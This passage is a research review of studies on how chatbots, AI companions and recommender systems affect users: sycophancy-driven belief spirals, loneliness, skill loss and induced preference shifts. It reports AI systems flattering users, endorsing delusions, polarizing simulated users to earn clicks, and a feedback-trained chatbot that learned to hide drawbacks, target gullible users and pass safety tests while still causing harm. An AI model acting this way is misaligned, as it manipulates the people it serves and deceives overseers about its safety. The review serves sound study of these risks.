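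Batista and Griffiths explain mathematically why such a loop teaches people nothing. An honest chatbot would draw its examples from the world, so a user who updated correctly would gradually approach the truth, but a sycophantic chatbot draws them from whatever hypothesis she has just proposed. Averaged over many users, beliefs then do not change. But each user who keeps her hypothesis sees repeated examples that fit it and becomes surer of it. Mistakenly believing that the examples are a fair sample is enough to cause this, even without bias or wishful thinking. In a test with 557 people, participants found a hidden number rule about five times as often from random examples as from an ordinary chatbot's examples.

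### A Bayesian model of delusional spirals

Some people have become certain of outlandish ideas after long conversations with chatbots, and *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that current chatbots still show behaviour typical of those conversations. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether this could happen to someone who always applied Bayes' rule correctly. Their imaginary user wonders whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, but she begins at 50%. A conversation has 100 rounds, each with four steps:

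1. She voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one of them. An impartial reply passes on one at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
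4. She updates her belief as if the reply were impartial.

Chandra and colleagues simulated conversations between a user and a chatbot whose replies were each sycophantic with probability π and otherwise impartial. The chatbot was not programmed to convince the user of anything. They ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π, from 0 to 1, and counted a conversation as a "catastrophic" spiral if the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines were dangerous.

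With these settings, each report changes her odds by a factor of 1.5, so she reaches that point once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve. The chance of this is below 1% with an impartial chatbot. It rises to about one half with a chatbot that always flatters, because the first opinion she happens to voice determines which way her beliefs move. Flattery in a tenth of replies was enough to raise the rate significantly. A little early bad luck makes her more doubtful about vaccines, so she voices doubts more often and gets more support for them. A simulated chatbot that sometimes made up claims at random also caused spirals, but fewer at every level, so fitting the falsehoods to the user's opinion does additional harm.

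Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to true evidence. Spirals became rarer but still increased with π, because the chatbot could still choose which evidence to show. In the model, a randomly chosen headline misleads the user 40% of the time. If the chatbot can search two headlines for one that supports her fear, it finds one 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), without saying anything false. Once she mostly voices the fear, a chatbot that always flatters will therefore give her more evidence for it than against it.

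Another remedy was to warn the user. She knows how a flattering chatbot chooses its replies, but she has to infer how often this one flatters while she is making up her mind about vaccines. A heavy flatterer is easy to detect, so she discounts what it tells her and her belief stays near 50%. Spirals were much rarer than for the unwarned user, though still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. With both remedies, the increase in spirals remained significant from π = 0.2 upward. For a warned user, a flatterer that told only the truth was more misleading than one that could lie, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than lying.

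The remaining risk to a warned user is small. By Bayes' rule, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues answer that small rates matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Even with a warning, a user who rightly distrusts a heavy flatterer avoids false certainty but doesn't learn that vaccines are safe.

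In the paper's title, "ideal" describes only the user's reasoning. The unwarned user starts with a false belief about the chatbot, and in the model she cannot come to doubt it. Neither user can check the chatbot's answers with another source, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a sister. The fading scenario depends on the same isolation, so premise 1 needs evidence that people actually stop taking their questions elsewhere.

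Real users can do better than the unwarned user in the model. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants which way they leaned on a range of choices before some of them consulted a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it, yet the conversations brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Participants still saw roughly three opposing arguments for every five supporting ones. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery allow for it and keep the useful information. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the effect but did not push people further apart than they would have been without a chatbot. Each participant made ten separate decisions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone returns to the same idea for weeks. Choices converged more among people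 who used AI at least once a week than among less frequent users, which may mean that some people learn to discount flattery with practice.

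## What chatbots and AI companions do to the people who rely on them

People's messages to chatbots are rarely about their private lives. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. Such topics made up 3.2% of conversations in the chat histories of the study's own participants, who were regular ChatGPT users in 2026.

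Personal use of chatbots is common when measured by people rather than messages. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, although only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users had turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few had used companionship products. These figures are compatible with the message counts. If a woman asks a chatbot to fix forty spreadsheets and then asks it once whether to leave her husband, the share of personal messages hardly changes, but that question may matter more to her life than all the others.

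Part of Premise 1 is that this attention is growing. General use of chatbots clearly has grown, but social use may not have. Folk and Dunn followed 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries for a year (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey round, 26–30% had recently used chatbots for social purposes, and the average frequency of social use did not change significantly.

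### Records of 1.5 million conversations

The largest set of usage records comes from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom worked at Anthropic, used AI models to screen and rate 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The models rated the risk of three forms of situational disempowerment: distorted beliefs, distorted value judgments and distorted actions. When the researchers compared the models' ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one step of each other on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe".

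Severe cases of each danger occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The most common was a severe risk of distorting reality, at 0.076%. About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorting reality and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

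These ratings mostly measure potential harm. If a man asks the chatbot whether his brother treated him unfairly and accepts its verdict, the conversation can count as risky even if he would have reached the same verdict alone. Sharma and colleagues also searched for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted following advice. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice often has no reason to tell the chatbot.

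The users who regretted sending messages drafted by the chatbot had mostly written to partners, former partners and relatives, and some felt they should have trusted their own intuition. Among the people who had adopted false beliefs, some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, but most showed no regret and went on believing. This second response is more worrying for the fading scenario, because people who don't notice a loss have no reason to correct it.

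The risk also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Someone who uses a chatbot mainly to talk about her marriage therefore runs a much higher risk than the overall rate.

To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues assessed over 500,000 older conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards personal topics cannot fully explain this, because the share also rose within the riskiest topics. New Claude models came out at about the time of the increase, but users may also have become more willing to confide, or a different group of people may have started leaving ratings.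 Better models could also produce such a rise if they made fewer simple mistakes, because users would leave fewer complaints about wrong answers and personal conversations would make up more of the rated sample.

Users gave a thumbs-up to risky conversations more often than to conversations in general. They also favoured those in which they had apparently come to believe something false, but not those in which they regretted an action. Training on such ratings could encourage disempowering answers, as it can encourage flattery, but the effect in practice is less clear. When Sharma and colleagues used a standard Anthropic reward model to pick the best of several answers to 360 invented prompts, the rate of disempowering answers changed little.

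The main gap in these records is that they don't show how people would have judged the same situations without a chatbot. Friends also flatter people, draft bad messages for them and tell them their husbands are narcissists. Researchers have to run experiments to find out whether chatbots make people's judgment worse.

### Flattery and quarrels

Disputes are a good test of flattery because people who ask about their own would like to hear that they were right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged all 2,000 writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of cases.

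Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, which was randomly assigned to endorse or disapprove of what they had done. Afterwards, people with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those with the disapproving one, and about half a point less willing to apologise, change their behaviour or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's dispute. In one of these, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its flattery affected them just as much.

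Random assignment means the chatbots caused these differences. But the experiments measured intentions right after a single exchange, so nobody knows whether people went on to apologize less. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap may come from the disapproving chatbot making people more contrite than they would have been on their own.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did compare a flattering chatbot with a neutral one, which presented several points of view and took no side. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result suggests that flattery does less damage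 relative to neutral advice than relative to honest criticism. Which comparison matters depends on whom the chatbot replaces, since a woman who would otherwise have asked a blunt sister loses more than one who would have asked nobody.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. By the end, people with the flattering version were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral chatbot were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others.

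The drop in satisfaction seems to come from comparing the chatbot with other people. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, but with the flattering one this gap almost disappeared. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions unlabeled, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging version tended to praise its objectivity.

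This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 1, since it concerns where people would take their questions. But the changes were small, and the researchers set the schedule and supplied the topics. Unlike many chatbots in everyday use, the ones in the trial kept no memory between conversations, so the trial may have understated how much chatbots attract people.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

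AI companions seem to reduce loneliness in the short run. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) describes a week-long experiment that measured people's loneliness before and after each day's conversation with a chatbot. Loneliness averaged 36.6 points before a conversation, and conversations reduced it by about 7.6 points, which was more than participants had expected. People in the control group, who did not talk to the chatbot, also became less lonely over the week. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. The experiment could detect relief on the day, but not whether months of use leave someone less lonely or lead them to stop calling their friends.

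Longer trials have mostly found no lasting benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had people either chat with a companion every day for three weeks or play word games. Across the 183 participants, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could miss a modest effect in either direction, but it is evidence against the idea that ordinary users quickly become dependent on companions.

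In a larger trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so this finding is a correlation, and lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

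Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, an adjustment to a language model's internal activity, to make five versions of the same chatbot, with tones ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 people to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points.

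Attachment did not fade in the same way. People who used a warm version reported more sadness when conversations ended and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, both by about 6 points out of 100. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect, and extreme warmth put people off. But the warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month in very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, perhaps because the political conversations did some good.

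About 23% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that also occurs in addiction. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one. The trial measured wanting by how sad people felt at the end of a conversation. That sadness rose mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a routine. The trial still gives some support to premise 2, because the warm versions made people want more of that kind of company without making them better off.

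### Two weeks without a chatbot

Trials that give people a chatbot reveal little about those who have relied on one for years, so Zhao and colleagues took chatbots away from regular users. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and paid a random half to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages.

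The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.1 standard deviations, about the distance between the 50th and 54th percentiles. They also met more people in person each day, and that difference grew over the two weeks. Two weeks after they could use chatbots again, the effect on loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

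This result is unusual because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and few had been looking for company. Some described asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas when they would normally have asked the chatbot, and others said they had more free time or fewer distractions. Asking someone a practical question can lead to a conversation about other things, and people who ask a chatbot instead have fewer of these conversations. The result fits the part of premise 1 about questions people once took to each other. It also suggests that counting companionship messages misses much of the effect.

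The trial has several weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, so some may have described the benefit they expected. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Anyone who felt unable to manage without a chatbot would probably not have signed up. And 42% of the two-week group described little or no change in their social lives.

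Two weeks after the trial, the group that had abstained for longer also felt more competent and more autonomous, each by about 0.18 standard deviations. These are among the few experimental results that bear directly on agency, but they concern how people felt, and neither difference was significant when the abstention ended. The later differences could reflect a delayed benefit or chance.

### Lonely people may look for companions

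People who use companions heavily are often unhappy, for at least two possible reasons. The companion may be crowding out better company, or unhappy people may be seeking out companions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when they surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters. Their paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026.

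Only 11.8% of these users said they used the platform mainly for companionship, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". Those who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbot intensively or told it a great deal about themselves. Stanford University (2026) pointed out that confiding in other people, by contrast, usually improves well-being. In general, though, more intensive use of the chatbot went with higher well-being.

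People with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. A survey at one point in time would therefore find companion users unhappier than non-users, even if companions had no effect on them or helped them a little.

Folk and Dunn followed the same people over time and, according to Hedrih, found that emotional isolation and chatbot use seemed to influence each other. People who felt more isolated used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used them more felt more isolated four months later. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, weaker connection still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict weaker connection. They called their analysis exploratory and urged caution.

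Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they already did so. This suggests some people drift into companionship from other uses. People who remained heavily engaged spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

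The researchers interpret this as displacement, meaning that time with the companion replaces time with people. But they measured in-person contact and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so a person's friends may have moved away before she turned to the chatbot. The estimated effects are also very small, and nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return. Zhao and colleagues' experiment makes displacement more plausible, because participants met others more often when they gave up chatbots. However, none of these studies shows the average user coming close to withdrawing from human company.

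### Delusions

Averages are little use for judging rare, severe harms. Doctors usually learn about new ones from case reports, which are detailed accounts of single patients. In *"You're Not Crazy"* (2025), the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. The delusion went away after she was hospitalized and took antipsychotic medication.

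She had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescription stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Three months later the illness returned, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, gone back to the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily. Because there were so many possible causes, her doctors could not determine what part the chatbot played. The logs do establish that the chatbot supported the delusion as it developed, which a doctor could not learn from a patient's memory alone.

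The delusional conversations that Mehta and colleagues examined and the records that Sharma and colleagues studied provide similar evidence. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of surveillance and persecution, or told users that they were prophets or divine beings. The chatbot seldom invented these ideas. Most often the user proposed one, the chatbot endorsed it, and the user built on the endorsement, as the belief-spiral model describes.

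None of this evidence shows how common the illness is. Researchers choose case reports and collections of delusional chats because something went wrong, and a transcript cannot support a diagnosis. People had delusions about radio and television long before chatbots, and some of today's patients would have become ill anyway, with delusions about another technology. To learn whether chatbots cause additional cases or only change what the delusions are about, researchers would need to compare rates of psychosis among similar people with different levels of chatbot use.

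Even a confirmed increase in psychosis would be weak evidence for the fading scenario. Families and doctors notice psychosis, and treatment often helps. The scenario depends on far more people changing in ways too mild to send anyone to a hospital.

### Working alone after getting help

Premise 3 also concerns ability. People can take back a delegated task only if they can still do it, so it matters how well they perform once the help is gone.

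Much of the evidence comes from students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with roughly 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old, did 48% better on practice problems than students without it, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. The paper also covers millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform and reports that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them. This second study is weaker evidence of cause because it compared different kinds of problem, and supervised with unsupervised work, without assigning anyone to use AI. However, it covered ordinary schoolwork over almost three years.

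These students never learned a skill, rather than losing one they had. A payroll clerk who learned her job before AI arrived might keep her knowledge for decades, while her successor never learns it. If so, most of the loss would happen between generations, and nobody would experience it as a decline.

Using AI can also make adults perform worse without it within a single session. In an experiment reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading-comprehension problems, about half of them with AI help that the researchers removed before the last three problems. Participants who lost the help solved 76% of those three, compared with 89% for those who never had it, and they skipped more of them. The researchers had found the same pattern with mathematics. People don't lose the ability to read in an hour, so the likelier explanation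 is that participants had become less willing to struggle with a problem, or had missed the practice that the others got. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

Not every test finds harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a board game with or without AI advice and then played unaided. The advice helped people while they had it, but afterwards they did not do reliably better or worse than the others. Among those who had received advice, the people who did best with it tended to do worst alone.

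How people used the advice seemed to matter. Participants who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages, explaining their own reasoning to the AI, later beat the group that had never had help by almost two discs a game. The researchers did not assign anyone to do this, so these participants may have been the keener players. If the habit itself helps, then a chatbot can also strengthen the abilities that, according to premise 3, it will weaken, at least for people who keep thinking while they use it.

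In the same experiment, after playing without advice, people who had previously received it rated their own success more highly than people who never had, although they had not reliably played better. People who overestimate themselves in this way may believe they could take a task back from the software long after they no longer can.

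## How a recommender system can change what people want

According to Premise 2, feeds and chatbots cause preference shifts, meaning that they change the wants they serve. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) divides wants into momentary urges, practical goals, long-term commitments and values, and these can change independently. A man who starts watching poker videos every night has a new urge, but he may still be saving for a house and still think gambling is foolish. Formal models of recommender systems mostly cover urges, because they infer wants from clicks. Even a model that predicts clicks accurately does not show whether people's aims in life change.

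### Serving, revealing and changing a preference

Suppose a woman now watches beekeeping videos every evening. Her feed could have played any of four parts in this:

- It served a preference if she already liked bees and it found her good videos.
- It revealed a preference if she had never come across such a video, and the first one showed that she liked them.
- It changed a preference as a side effect if it picked the videos because she clicked on them, and months of watching made her much fonder of bees.
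- It changed a preference because the change pays if it showed her videos she didn't much like, since people who sit through a few of them click more afterwards.

Viewing figures often can't show whether a recommender has changed people's preferences or only revealed them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how temporarily promoting one kind of content can keep a feed different after the promotion ends, because the recommender learns from users' responses to it. People may then watch more of that content even though their tastes haven't changed.

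In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) distinguish preference changes that are side effects from those that help the system earn reward. They imagine training the same system in a world where recommendations cannot affect anyone's preferences. If it would make the same recommendations there, any shift in preferences in the real world is a side effect. If it would make different ones, changing the user is part of how it earns reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a similar definition of intention, in which an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its objective. This definition does not refer to consciousness.

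A change in users' preferences that is a side effect can harm them just as much as one that raises the metric the recommender optimizes. But a change that raises the metric is likely to grow as the recommender improves, whereas a side effect has no particular tendency to.

### When influence is manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found that definitions of manipulation draw on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and that each has problems. A system may have an incentive to manipulate but never act on it, and researchers disagree about how to measure intent in software. Harm is not clearly necessary, because making organ donation the default steers people in a way many consider beneficial. Carroll and colleagues thought covertness was probably necessary, but *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that guilt trips are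 a problem for that view. For example, a mother who sighs that she will be alone again at Christmas can manipulate her family while hiding very little.

A workable definition of manipulation is changing what a person believes, wants or does, without force or threats, when the change serves the manipulator's aim and the person would object to the method if she understood it. This covers guilt trips, since people can recognize one and still object to it.

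Some advertising is manipulative and some is not. A poster for cheap strawberries may make a passer-by want some, but she knows the poster's purpose and doesn't object. A betting company that works out when a recovering gambler is at his weakest, and sends him an offer then, is manipulating him. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs persuade through fear more than argument, yet many smokers would accept them.

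Teaching is supposed to change people. A piano teacher tries to make her pupils want to practise, and software that picks mathematics exercises would be useless if it didn't change what pupils believe. Neither is manipulative if the pupils would accept the method once they understood it. But a teacher who undermines her pupils' confidence so that they keep paying for lessons is manipulating them. Similarly, a woman who recommends a novel because she thinks her friend will like it isn't being manipulative, but the same recommendation would be manipulative if the publisher were secretly paying her.

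By this definition, a feed that shifts people's preferences as a side effect does not manipulate them, although the company may still be to blame. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the law could attribute intention to an AI system based on its designers' intentions, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects. The last of these resembles negligence.

Like Frankfurt's account of free will, this definition has trouble with influence that also changes what a person objects to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to increase her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and truly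 content, with no objection to a change that would have horrified her beforehand. Counting only her earlier view would protect Alice, but the same rule would condemn a good deal of schooling, since many children object to learning subjects such as algebra.

### Why planning ahead can reward a preference shift

Suppose a feed gets at most one click per session. When it shows a certain user what she likes, she clicks in half of her sessions, so 100 sessions bring 50 clicks. She clicks in only 40% of sessions that show other content, but ten of those sessions would change her so that she clicks in 70% of later ones. The first ten sessions would then bring 4 clicks and the remaining 90 would bring 63, for a total of 67 instead of 50.

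A system that maximizes clicks in the next session alone never makes the change, because that would lower the chance of a click from 50% to 40%. The same system does make the change if it plans over all 100 sessions, because the expected total rises from 50 clicks to 67.

The ten sessions bring 4 clicks instead of 5. Each later session brings 0.2 extra clicks, so the system recovers the lost click after five more sessions, and the change increases total clicks over any horizon longer than 15 sessions. Many systems also discount the future by weighting each session at a fixed fraction of the one before. In this example, the change then increases the discounted total only if that fraction is above about 0.9.

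This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and without the program having any concept of a person or a preference. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. If users tend to click more after a run of certain content, training makes the program show such runs more often.

A company can get the same result from systems that plan only one session ahead if it chooses between them by their long-term clicks. Suppose it tests two such systems, and one has a faulty estimate that makes it show the other content for the first ten sessions. If the company compares their clicks after ten sessions, it drops the faulty version, which has 4 clicks against 5. If it waits for 100 sessions, it keeps the faulty version, which has 67 against 50.

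The arithmetic is the same whether the other content is chess lessons or conspiracy theories. It also assumes that ten sessions can change someone, which only studies of real people can establish.

### Simulations of the incentive

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this worry well known in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences so that they become more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zachfreitasgroff, 2021) quotes this passage and calls it bold and surprising. As the example shows, whether Russell's claim is true depends on how far ahead the system is trained to optimize.

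*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) notes that a system can predict clicks more accurately either by making better predictions or by changing its users, for example by altering their interests or driving away the unpredictable ones. The paper calls an incentive hidden if the program behaves as though it were absent, and uses small tests to see what makes a program act on it. In one test, a program repeatedly plays a game against its own previous move. A selfish move gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round, so a program that maximizes only its current score should always choose it.

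Simple one-step programs almost always acted only for immediate points. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop that trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to give up points now for points later, although each was still set to maximize only its immediate points. The outer loop had selected programs that did well over the longer run, as the company does when it compares two versions after 100 sessions. A standard method called Q-learning also learned to give up immediate points in three of five runs without any outer loop, because the program's habit of repeating moves made cooperation look better than it was.

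They also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, and that people use the service more when the top article interests them, so some drift was certain. Over 20 runs, recommenders with the outer loop became accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users more. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra drift only in those that were right more than 60% of the time. Rotating the programs among separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

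Kasirzadeh and Evans called the problem "user tampering" and tested it with a reinforcement learning program that planned ahead. The program made 30 recommendations to each of five kinds of simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. Based on some research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing an article from the opposing side makes people click more often on their own side's articles, up to 75% of the time.

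With left-wing users, the program learned what they liked in roughly the first quarter of the session. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed these users, now more polarized, left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly gave centrists what they already liked, because it could not polarize them in this simulation. It used the same strategy on polarizable users who were not part of its training.

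Polarizing people gained the program very few extra clicks, however. A crude rule that recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful one earned about as many. A company could have given up tampering and lost almost no clicks, but repeated training kept producing programs that tampered. The simulation had only three sources and one built-in way to change people, so it shows that a program can learn to tamper but not how often real ones do.

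Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could detect that a recommender would shift users' preferences before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They also trained recommenders with a penalty for shifting preferences. The penalty encouraged them to choose items that would also suit the user's original preferences and those she would have developed with a random feed.

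The simulated users drifted toward preferences that were easier to satisfy, and some preferences made users' choices more predictable. This table shows total engagement with the items each recommender led users to choose, followed by those items' value under the two other sets of preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | By original preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
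| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its recommendations would have been worth nothing to users judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely fixed this and reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues described that reduction as slight, but a company that depends on advertising might not. For the one-step system, the penalty improved all three figures. The long-horizon recommenders kept the same ranking when the researchers had to estimate preferences from behaviour instead of taking them directly from the simulation. But the researchers had deliberately designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and they acknowledged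 that real settings may lack this feature.

In a 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues modeled preferences as changing along with the rest of the world. In one example, a user named Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one is worth −100 to him. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one is then worth +100 to him. A system that adds up his satisfaction as he feels it at each moment will convert him if it plans over more than two steps. More generally, they proved that in simplified cases where a user can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the best long-run average is higher after it than without it. In the worked example, the average is 70% with the switch and 50% without it.

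Shortening the horizon removes some incentives but creates others. A system that optimises only for the immediate response favours clickbait, which gets clicks now but reduces trust later. Systems that account for later effects can learn to avoid it, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Chatbots can have similar incentives when companies train them on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The researchers assumed that those who did it would enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Although each conversation lasted only two turns, the chatbot learned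 to raise its ratings by leaving out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

In another setting, users asked for support in doing something harmful they already wanted to do, so encouraging them was closer to flattery than to changing what they wanted. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else ordinary advice. The researchers had made this easier by writing hints of gullibility into those users' backgrounds. Adding safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations helped more but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

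These simulated ratings were cruder than real ones, and the model is now old. But companies have since encountered a mild version of the problem. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update because it was sycophantic.

### Shifted from what?

To say that a system changed someone's preferences, we need to know what they would otherwise have been. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the football videos she sees in January and 70% in June. Her interest has risen by 20 points since January. If a random feed would have left her at 45%, her own feed raised her interest by 25 points. If she would otherwise have used a rival app that took her to 75%, her feed lowered it by 5 points. All three comparisons can be correct, but each could support a different conclusion about the feed's effect.

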